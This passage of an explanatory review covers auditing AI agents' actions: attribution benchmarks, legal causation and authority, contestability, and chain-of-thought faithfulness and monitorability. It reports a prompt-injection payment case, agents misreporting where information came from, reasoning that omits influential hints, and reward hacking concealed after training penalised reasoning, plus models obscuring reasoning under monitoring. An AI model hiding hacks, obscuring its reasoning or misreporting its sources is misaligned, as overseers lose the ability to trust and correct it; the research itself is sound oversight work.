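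The paper doesn't name the model that computed the probabilities, and the choice of model could matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues applied temporal gain to their own benchmark with three small proxy models, it ranked the labelled source first in 26%, 7% and 0.1% of cases. With the proxy that scored 0.1%, the labelled source was still among the top three in 42% of cases.

### Asking about one aspect of an action

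Because different parts of an action can have different sources, Liu and colleagues' method takes the auditor's question as an input.

The program first uses the question to write an alternative to what the agent did. If the auditor asks where a value came from, the alternative is an action that doesn't commit to that value. A proxy model reads the trajectory and a prompt that offers the real action and the alternative as options A and B. The program measures how strongly the proxy favours the real action, repeats this with the letters swapped, and averages the two results. It then calculates how sensitive this preference is to each token in the history. The score of token i is

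w_i = a_i × exp(R_i / τ)

where a_i is the size of the gradient at that token, R_i is the similarity between the token and the words of the question, and τ controls how much the similarity counts. To score a component, the program adds up its tokens' scores and divides by the square root of their number, so that long components don't win merely by being long.

The complete system uses three proxies with two or three billion parameters each. If all three rank the same component first, the system names it as the source. This happens for 38% of questions, and the answer is right 77% of the time. Otherwise, a slightly larger language model reads the proxies' top candidates and chooses one.

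Liu and colleagues tested the system on A3Bench, their benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions. The main comparison used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The closest competitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the models that they simply prompted to read the trajectory and answer.

| What the question asks for | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The policy clause that governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
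| The step that established a value in the tool call | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| The earlier failure that led to the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| The origin of an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and it depends on the language model that settles disagreements. When Liu and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that combines the three rankings, accuracy fell to 57.2%, below Sonnet's. The attribution scores help produce a short list, but on their own they are no better than asking a good model to read the log.

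The differences between kinds of question matter more than the total. Liu and colleagues' system is better for finding which clause applied to the refund, and Sonnet is better for finding where the $80 came from. In 73% of its mistakes about values, Liu and colleagues' system picked a later mention of the value instead of the step that introduced it. In one run, a tool result supplied a customer's ZIP code at step 12 and the agent reused it at step 17. The system named step 17, so a tool call absorbed the credit, as the reasoning did earlier.

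Recovering the whole path from source to action is even harder. The system found exactly the right set of intermediate steps for 29.8% of questions, and Sonnet did so for 30.1%. The system's fixed limit of four steps is part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues gave the system the number of steps to return, which an auditor wouldn't know, its figure rose to 45.8%.

### Runs that failed

Older work covers only failed runs and aims to identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark Who&When (2025) contains logs of failed tasks by groups of cooperating agents, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. Liu and colleagues quote its results for three ways of prompting GPT-4o. On logs from automatically generated agent groups, the three methods found the exact step in 14% to 17% of cases, compared with 19% for random guessing. On logs from hand-built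 groups, they found it in 4% to 9%, compared with 4% for guessing. They identified the responsible agent more often, in up to 53% of cases.

Liu and colleagues' own system did better but was still usually wrong, finding the exact step in 24% and 16% of cases. More recent benchmarks vary the task. In TELBench, a system must find the faulty passage in the work of research agents, and in ATBench it must identify the source of a risk, the kind of failure and the harm. On ATBench, Liu and colleagues' system identified the source of the risk 39% of the time, or 43% after they adapted its prompt. A model trained for the benchmark reached about 47%.

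Chaduvula and colleagues conclude from failed runs that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in agents' trajectories, while checking the logs against a list of rules can. Their experiment doesn't test this conclusion, though it may be true.

Chaduvula and colleagues took 50 runs in which OpenAI's o4-mini handled customer service for an airline. GPT-5 read each log and judged which of six standards the agent had violated, such as keeping track of the situation or using tools correctly. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the six judgements into a predicted chance of success, and applied SHAP to it.

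The SHAP scores therefore explain only the regression's predictions, not why a particular run failed, as the researchers acknowledge. SHAP received only six yes-or-no answers, with no tool results, customer messages or other components, so it couldn't have found the step where a run went wrong. Any method given only those answers would have the same limit.

The scores are also easy to misread because they are averaged without regard to whether each is positive or negative. Correct tool use ranked third in importance, with an average score of 0.415, close behind the top two, but this doesn't show that incorrect tool use made the agent fail. Runs in which GPT-5 identified incorrect tool use succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the others.

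The main finding from the rule-checking also has problems. When the agent lost track of the situation, it succeeded in 37.5% of runs, compared with 73.5% otherwise. The paper's abstract describes this as a 49% reduction, which is relative; the absolute drop is 36 percentage points. The success counts are also inconsistent. One table lists 28 successes in 50 runs, but the percentages in two others are correct only if there were 31. Losing track may also be a symptom of a run that was already going badly. Rule-checking shows an auditor what went wrong in a particular run, which is valuable, but it doesn't measure what influenced the agent.

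### Influence or relevance?

All the accuracy figures for agents depend on labels that are judgements. Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues had language models propose the labels, with varying amounts of human checking. None of the three groups established a label by removing the component and running the agent again. Liu and colleagues say that they trace an action's basis in the visible history, not its causes inside the acting model.

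A label of this kind records which component a careful reader would consider responsible. For the refund, many readers would choose the delay notice. If the note had actually prompted the payment, the benchmark would score a method that identified the note lower than one that chose the delay notice, because it rewards the plausible answer. The labels are probably most reliable for attacks. When an agent sends a stranger private data right after reading an instruction to do so, there is little doubt about the cause, so an auditor hardly needs attribution scores.

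Careful readers also disagree about which step was the source. In 17.6% of Liu and colleagues' cases, at least one of two reviewers questioned the labelled source, and the researchers found that all these objections reflected plausible alternatives. Without the disputed cases, their system still beat Sonnet on all questions together, by 70.4% to 67.9%, but Sonnet scored higher on the average over the four kinds of question, by 66.4% to 65.0%. Chen and colleagues require exactly one primary cause per action, which would force a choice between the note and the delay notice even if the agent had needed both.

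One result suggests that these benchmarks mainly reward relevance. Some of the A3Bench runs came from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so Liu and colleagues could compute scores on the acting model itself. Scores from two of IBM's Granite models ranked the labelled sources higher on average than Qwen's own scores did, although the Granite models reproduced Qwen's actions much less often. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a proxy doesn't need to behave like the acting model. But if the labels recorded what Qwen had depended on, one would expect Qwen's own gradients to have an advantage. The result isn't conclusive, because gradients are noisy and another model's may be less so.

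Tang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that most of the original sources can be found by looking for related text. They tried their program with a simple measure of similarity in meaning, which uses no information about how any model processed the conversation. Tracing backwards with this measure found 76.5% of the original sources in the GPT-4.1 runs, compared with about 89% for attention weights on two of the proxies. Similarity did much worse than attention at finding the links between turns.

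Relevance helps an auditor find which clause applies or where a number first appeared. Presenting relevance as influence is a problem, especially when the method uses the wording of the question. For two of their three proxies, Liu and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which gives a word about 20 times the weight of one whose similarity to the question is 0.3 lower. Asking whether high ratings had led to the refund would therefore tend to raise the score of any component that mentions ratings. The method is designed to follow the question, but an auditor who already suspected the ratings could easily mistake the result for independent confirmation.

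The rankings are safer to use as a list of things to test. In A3Bench, the agent had typically taken 23 steps before the action, and each proxy ranked the labelled source in its top five for 81% to 87% of questions. An auditor could remove each of the five in turn, rerun the agent, and see whether it ends differently.

It is unclear how well even this would work for the agents that companies use now. The runs in these studies came mostly from older models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, and the more recent Qwen3.5-9B is small. The runs were also short. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, runs averaged 7 to 22 components, depending on the type of action and its source, and the longest had 97. Both methods they tested did worse when the cause was further from the action, so longer runs will probably be harder.

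## Does knowing what influenced an action show whether it was permitted?

Even if an auditor overcomes these difficulties and knows for certain which components led an agent to act, that alone doesn't settle whether the rules allowed the action, as the refund case showed. A legal inquiry may concern the cause of an action, the authority for it, or a reason that justifies it, and an attribution score measures at most the cause.

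### Who chose the payee?

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, illustrate the difference with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The number has to influence the transfer, because the agent can't pay Alice without it. But the tool has no authority over who gets the money, because the user chose Alice.

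Now suppose the tool result contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory instead, and the agent follows it. The tool result again strongly influences the transfer, but nobody with authority chose the payee. To tell the two transfers apart, the auditor has to compare the payee with the user's request. Both should be in the audit record, and comparing them doesn't require attribution scores.

Authority is also different from justification. If the user forgot that Alice's invoice was already settled and asked the agent to pay it, the second transfer would be authorised but unjustified. An agent that paid the user's overdue electricity bill without being asked might have an excellent reason but no authority.

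### The same action with a different score

Ahad and colleagues tested whether an influence score reflects authority. They built 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one version of each case, the user supplied a value the action needed, and in another, a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect did not change between these versions. They also compared the authorised action with an unauthorised one of the same kind, such as a transfer to Mallory.

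The score, based on leave-one-out, is the support the action gets from the user's request minus the support it gets from outside material, such as tool results. A lower score is treated as a stronger sign of an attack. Two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B, served as scorers.

| Change | Average shift, Llama | Cases that moved towards "attack" | Average shift, Gemma | Cases that moved towards "attack" |
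|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool supplies the value instead of the user | −1.18 | 24 of 24 | −1.01 | 24 of 24 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | 17 of 24 | −0.46 | 23 of 24 |

On average, the harmless change moved the score more than the loss of authority did. This was true in 23 individual cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma. Unauthorised actions scored worse on average, so the score does contain some information about attacks. But a cut-off low enough to clear every authorised action also cleared 75% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

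The sample is small and artificial, and the researchers gave the scorers the unauthorised actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them, so the figures don't show how often real agents would produce such scores. The result of 24 out of 24 is more reliable than the sample size suggests, because any score that measures influence should shift when the source of a needed value moves. The relative size of the two shifts is less certain and could easily differ for other tasks.

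Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 decisions from 25 benchmark tasks that involved no attack. The user's request was the stronger influence in 75% of the cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17% of those where the agent had to look it up. An auditor who treated heavy reliance on tool results as a sign of wrongdoing would therefore suspect many agents that had done what they were told.

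### The "but for" test

Courts ask about causes, especially before they make someone pay for a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test in English-speaking countries is whether the victim would have suffered the harm "but for" the defendant's action. Leave-one-out applies almost the same test to a component, but measures how much less likely the outcome would have been without it.

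The test fails when either of two factors would have been enough on its own. *The law of causation*, a legal blog, recounts an example that the UK Supreme Court considered in an insurance case, *Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority and others* (2021). Two hunters shoot a hiker at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the hiker instantly. The hiker would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by the test, neither hunter caused the death. Leave-one-out likewise gives both the note and the delay notice a score of zero when either would have been enough for the refund.

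Courts don't accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable people each do something sufficient for the harm, both are liable. But if two people each had a duty to prevent a harm, and either one's failure to act was enough to let it happen, courts usually hold neither liable. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so a court can't derive liability from that structure alone.

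Legal theorists have proposed a broader test, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Each bullet passes, because it was enough by itself. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a related test in a system for auditing groups of agents and robots, and they also grade the result:

grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a minimal set of factors whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and W is any set of other factors that must be kept as they were for that removal to prevent it. A factor gets the highest grade of any such set X that it belongs to. Both shots must be removed to save the hiker, so each gets a grade of ½. If both shots had been needed to kill the hiker, removing one would have been enough, and each would get a grade of 1. The grade therefore distinguishes these two situations, which Shapley values can't do.

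In another example from the blog, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. Eight of them would have had to stop to save the bus, so each person's degree of responsibility is ⅛. These degrees add up to 2.5 because they are not shares of a total. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) proves, for a formal model of argument, that every but-for cause is also a cause under the definition that Du and Chen use. It also gives an example of a cause under that definition that fails the but-for test.

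The but-for test also identifies too many causes. The customer's question about the late order was a but-for cause of the refund, since the agent would not have looked at the order without it, but nobody would blame the customer. The law therefore has a second requirement, proximate cause, which excludes causes that are too remote or coincidental. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement is a matter of fact or of policy.

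An attacker could even arrange for an innocent party to be a but-for cause. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command if a particular innocent message is present and otherwise behaves well. Removing that message would have prevented the harm, so its sender gets the full grade of 1. *Audita* therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent breached a duty and the breach contributed to the outcome. It reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can also record a breach that made no difference to the outcome.

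### Was a forbidden factor used?

Influence scores are most useful in law when the law forbids the influence itself. For example, US law forbids employers to dismiss someone because of their sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the but-for test to this rule, which means courts must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An auditor could test a hiring agent this way by changing the sex stated in an application and measuring the effect on the chance of rejection.

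It is difficult to change only one attribute of a person. Gerald Bostock alleged that his employer had dismissed him for being gay. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, points out that if we change Bostock's sex but keep his attraction to men, we compare him with a heterosexual woman, who would presumably have kept her job. If we instead keep his sexual orientation, we compare him with a gay woman, who might have lost hers. The Supreme Court chose the heterosexual woman and found that the dismissal was because of sex. Krishnamurthi welcomes the outcome but argues that the Court gave no principled reason for choosing that comparison. An auditor who changes "he" to "she" in a CV must similarly decide whether to change the applicant's first name and membership of a men's football team, and the applicant's score may depend on that decision.

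Forbidden factors can also act together. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote describe a rejected applicant, a non-white woman, who would have got an interview if she had been a white man, but not if only her race or only her gender had been different. Changing one trait at a time would show no effect. With five protected traits and one alternative for each, an auditor would have 31 combinations to test. Other facts can stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a forbidden factor didn't matter, although a large effect is good evidence that it did.

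Attribution scores can't show whether a decision was proportionate. Suppose a bank's agent freezes a customer's account after one suspicious payment of $20. Attribution might show that the payment triggered the freeze, and suspicion of fraud is a legitimate ground for one. But a court would also want to know what harm the bank was trying to prevent, and whether blocking that one payment would have prevented it. The answer depends on the consequences of actions the agent didn't take, which the scores don't measure.

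### Was the decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods can't show that a decision was wrong either. They consider models that make yes-or-no decisions from a few facts about a person. For example, a lender can't know who will repay, so it lends when the facts suggest that the chance of repayment is above some threshold. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the facts put the applicant's chance above the threshold and the lender misjudged it.

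People usually challenge a model's decision when its explanation conflicts with common sense. A deep decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so at least one of these decisions is a mistake. But the mistake may be the hypothetical approval, in which case the actual refusal was correct.

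They make the point precisely with an artificial model. Each applicant has a value x between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. The model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The table uses their example, with one value changed slightly to put it clearly above the threshold.

| Applicant | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
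|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Lend |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | Lend | Lend |

Applicant A learns that an x of 0.26 would have secured the loan, and objects that the lender should treat such similar people alike. A is right about that, but the lender's mistake was approving B, not refusing A. Applicant C shows that attribution scores have the same problem. Near C, LIME would match the model perfectly and report that a higher x lowers the estimate, which is the reverse of the true relationship. Yet the model decides correctly for C and for everyone within 0.1 of C. So even a perfectly faithful explanation can show that a model is absurd without identifying a wrong decision.

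The proofs cover counterfactual explanations, LIME, and Anchors, which looks for conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other methods to do no better, but they don't prove this or study agents.

They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is proof that the model used incorrect facts, such as a record showing a parcel as six days late when it was eleven. Another is a relevant fact that the model did not take into account, such as the drafts of an essay that a student is accused of copying. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could have trained many such models, differing only in arbitrary choices, and 70% of them would refuse an applicant while 30% would approve. Whichever answer is right, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of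 being wrong about the applicant.

Huang and Grote give the best reply to this argument, although they don't address it directly. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to start a review, and they require an explanation to provide only the second kind. This standard seems too easy to meet if errors in similar cases count as evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues note that most models make an error in some similar case, so almost anyone could demand a review.

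The reply is more convincing for forbidden factors. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he either had one more year of experience or were white. They argue that he can challenge the decision on the basis of race, even though the difference in experience is a smaller change. This evidence concerns Kenji's own case, not a similar one. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that discrimination is a separate reason to contest a decision, so the two papers don't conflict on this point.

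An explanation can also help people see which missing fact to supply. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but it probably doesn't apply to this man, who has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation can help him see that his diagnosis casts doubt on the prediction, but only if he has considerable medical knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a related point from 2017, that even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

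If a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the applicant's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual explanation will reveal the error only if it mentions those debts. Showing applicants their records and asking whether they are correct, as Huang and Grote recommend, is a quicker way to find simple factual errors like this. A shop could do the same by showing a customer the delivery date its agent relied on.

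## Is the agent's own written reasoning a reliable explanation?

An auditor can read an agent's reasoning without computing anything, and would hardly need attribution scores if that reasoning accurately explained the agent's decision. In the refund case, the model wrote that the order was late, the customer was unhappy, and a refund would put things right. It didn't mention the stored note about high ratings, which may have influenced the decision more than anything the model wrote.

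### Before the action, after it, and in summary

Three kinds of text can be taken as an agent's reasons. The chain of thought is what the model writes before it acts. A requested explanation is what it writes afterward, for example when the shop asks why the agent paid. A reasoning summary is a condensed version of the chain of thought, which some providers show instead of the original.

The chain of thought can be part of the computation because the model takes its own text as input. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results and continue from them. For example, an agent that works out how many days a parcel is overdue may write the number and then use it. But the model doesn't need the text for every decision. The lookup result may already determine that the agent will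 issue the refund, and the justification it then writes doesn't affect the decision.

An explanation requested after an action can't have influenced that action. The model produces it by reading the trajectory, much as an outsider would. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) cites a study in which Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway looked up roughly what numbers of that size add up to, while others did more exact calculations. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

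An agent's later account of its actions can also be wrong about events that the log records. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to read an application from a university's financial-aid portal, but the researchers had removed the tool for reading it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their conclusions as if the information had come from the portal. An auditor could find this in the list of tool calls.

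Another weakness of a reasoning summary is that the acting model chose its action after reading the original reasoning, not the summary, which may leave out the one sentence an auditor needs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles, but software that calls the model receives only a cryptographic signature. Davies and Bearman (2026) mention in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that providers have reason to withhold the text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

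### Early experiments

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position in the next question even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whichever answer they gave.

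Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked a different question, which was whether the answer depended on the reasoning at all. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks and altered them in four ways:

- **Cutting it short:** they stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer. In algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. In three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.
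- **Adding a mistake:** they changed one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and, because 6% wasn't among the options, answered 4.67%.
- **Replacing it with dots:** the model did no better with a row of dots than with no reasoning, so it wasn't simply benefiting from the extra computation.
- **Rewording it:** accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words.

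The science results show that the model would usually have given the same answer without its reasoning, but not that the reasoning was false. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, while on the algebra problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. A set of logic questions didn't fit this pattern, because reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning in most tasks, an early sign that written reasoning might become less informative as models become more capable.

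The result for dots may not hold for every model. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models, particularly after suitable training, used filler like this to solve problems they had previously failed.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

These experiments used models that wrote a few sentences when prompted to think step by step. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by planting hints in questions, such as a statement that the answer is C. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

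Training a model to reason seems to help. In another experiment that Barez and colleagues report, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% and 59% also shows how much the result depends on the hints and on what researchers count as a mention.

*Lie to Me* (2026) ran the test on 12 open models, in 41,832 runs, and found that they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of influential hints. They acknowledged hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's opinion, less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The grading method made a large difference here too. The overall rate was 69.7% when a language model judged the reasoning and 82.6% with a method based mainly on matching words. For hints from a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Models often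 repeat an opinion without indicating that it influenced them, and graders have to decide whether that counts as acknowledging it. An auditor of the refund would face the same problem if the agent wrote that past refunds had earned high ratings and then discussed only the delay.

The study also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but not in the answer they gave the user. An auditor who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that is visible in the reasoning.

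Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model does many calculations in parallel, and any short text must leave most of them out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing more computation per question also increased the share of hints mentioned, to as much as 90%.

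This is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought because it omits something, but an omission can still mislead an auditor. If the refund depended on both the note and the delay, reasoning that mentions only the delay is incomplete rather than false, yet it would lead the shop to repair the wrong part of its system. The auditor also has the reasoning from only one run, produced with whatever amount of computation the operator paid for.

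### Hints that take work to use

A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore examines whether the chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it is incomplete. METR gave models hints that they could use only by working through several steps, and the models almost always wrote those steps down. METR also built a detector that could usually identify from the reasoning whether a model had used a hint, even when the model didn't acknowledge using it.

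METR recommends thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that the model's answers depended on its written reasoning most in algebra. It also suggests that an auditor is more likely to find an explanation for actions that require planning. An agent that steals money by setting up accounts, splitting payments and concealing the theft probably has to plan in writing, but it can refund $80 because a note praises refunds without doing so, since that decision is no harder than following a simple hint.

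### Measuring how much a monitor can learn

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for this in 2025, in which a monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds:

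- **Intervention:** researchers change the input, measure whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask the monitor to detect the influence.
- **Process:** researchers set problems that have only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the monitor looks for evidence of a known property of the result, such as whether an action might be harmful.

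The intervention test is closest to the auditor's question about the note. Researchers would run the refund case many times with the note and many times without it, and the monitor would have to infer from the reasoning whether the note had mattered. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, the score is

sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real influences that the monitor detects, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that always flags the note as an influence scores zero because it never clears a case, and one that guesses at random with even odds scores 0.25.

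Chance can make an intervention's effect look larger than it is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) samples 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without it. It uses some responses to select questions where the intervention has an effect, and others to compute the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions where random variation had exaggerated the effect.

Such tests show how informative a model's reasoning is on average. They don't show whether the reasoning in one disputed run is accurate, but a low score should make an auditor cautious about relying on that reasoning.

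### Current models

The written reasoning of some leading models has become less informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to Davies and Bearman, it can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. News reports have linked this to a design that lets the model compute more before each token, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed these reports. Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning is still readable and Google found no spontaneous attempts to disguise it.

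In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and after some design changes. METR's experiments are therefore less reassuring, because a hint that models could use only with written reasoning in 2025 may not require it now. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. They tracked these properties while testing models for the UK government before release.

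Another concern is controllability, a model's ability to reshape or obscure its reasoning when it knows that someone is monitoring it. Pachocki and colleagues found that this ability can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and with training on text that models wrote. OpenAI measured a substantial increase in GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic measured a slight one in Claude Mythos 5.1. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, Google found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak reassurance, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model, as *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out. Davies and Bearman note that a model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it.

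Anthropic's own audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models. Outsiders can't compare results across companies, because no company publishes a full set of faithfulness tests and companies measure faithfulness differently.

Some reasoning has also become hard to read. When OpenAI published examples from a case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning. An auditor who needs such interpretations has to trust whoever wrote them, which in this case was the company under scrutiny.

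### When training penalises the reasoning

A developer can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns its training reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases.

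Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

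The 61% fall is in the wording, and the number of hacks the model mentioned probably fell much less. If the 26% rise reflects the total number of hacks, the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the model's writing more than its behavior.

One small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. When researchers rewarded a model partly for how its reasoning looked to a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Google gives its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor can't tell from a trajectory whether the developer used such penalties, and would have to ask for training records.

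### Agents choosing and using tools

Most of these experiments used questions with a single answer. An agent must also choose tools and decide whether to believe their results, and its written reasoning may not match what it does. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plan, or its stated reason for using a tool, may be a plausible justification that has no effect on the outcome.

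*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) looked for the point where agents' reasoning and actions diverge, using a poker simulator that could calculate a reference action for every decision. The agents generally did what they had said they would do, but the stated decision didn't always follow from the reasoning. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret in one model, Claude Haiku, the model estimated the situation correctly but then broke its own stated rule. It made the more cautious choice in 99.5% of these cases. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so it was able to follow the rule. Something that its stated rule did not include was influencing it towards caution.

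In the refund case, for example, the agent might write down the ten-day rule, note that the parcel is six days late, and refund the money anyway. An auditor could see that the refund doesn't follow from the written reasoning, but not what outweighed the rule.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) shows that a doubt in an agent's reasoning may have no effect on its actions. In the study, 14 models received false results from a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model. On average, the agents accepted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. In some cases, an agent accepted a false result even though it had questioned the result in its reasoning or written the correct answer. An auditor who reads that an agent doubted a lookup result therefore can't assume that the agent took the doubt into account when it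 acted.

Researchers can also test what an agent's choice of tool depends on without reading its reasoning. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) adds a decoy that differs from the right tool in one way, such as requiring a password that the agent doesn't have. If the agent picks the decoy, it didn't take that difference into account. If it writes that it has checked the requirements and then picks the decoy that needs a password, its written reasoning is inaccurate.

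### Explanation or evidence?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. To trust an explanation, they require the stated reasons to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include everything relevant that affected it. They would still use chains of thought to communicate with people, but wouldn't treat them as explanations without further checks. They also think the problem may be lasting, because a single sequence of text can't capture many calculations that happen at the same time. In their sample of 1,000 papers involving chains of thought, about a quarter treated the text as a way to interpret the model.

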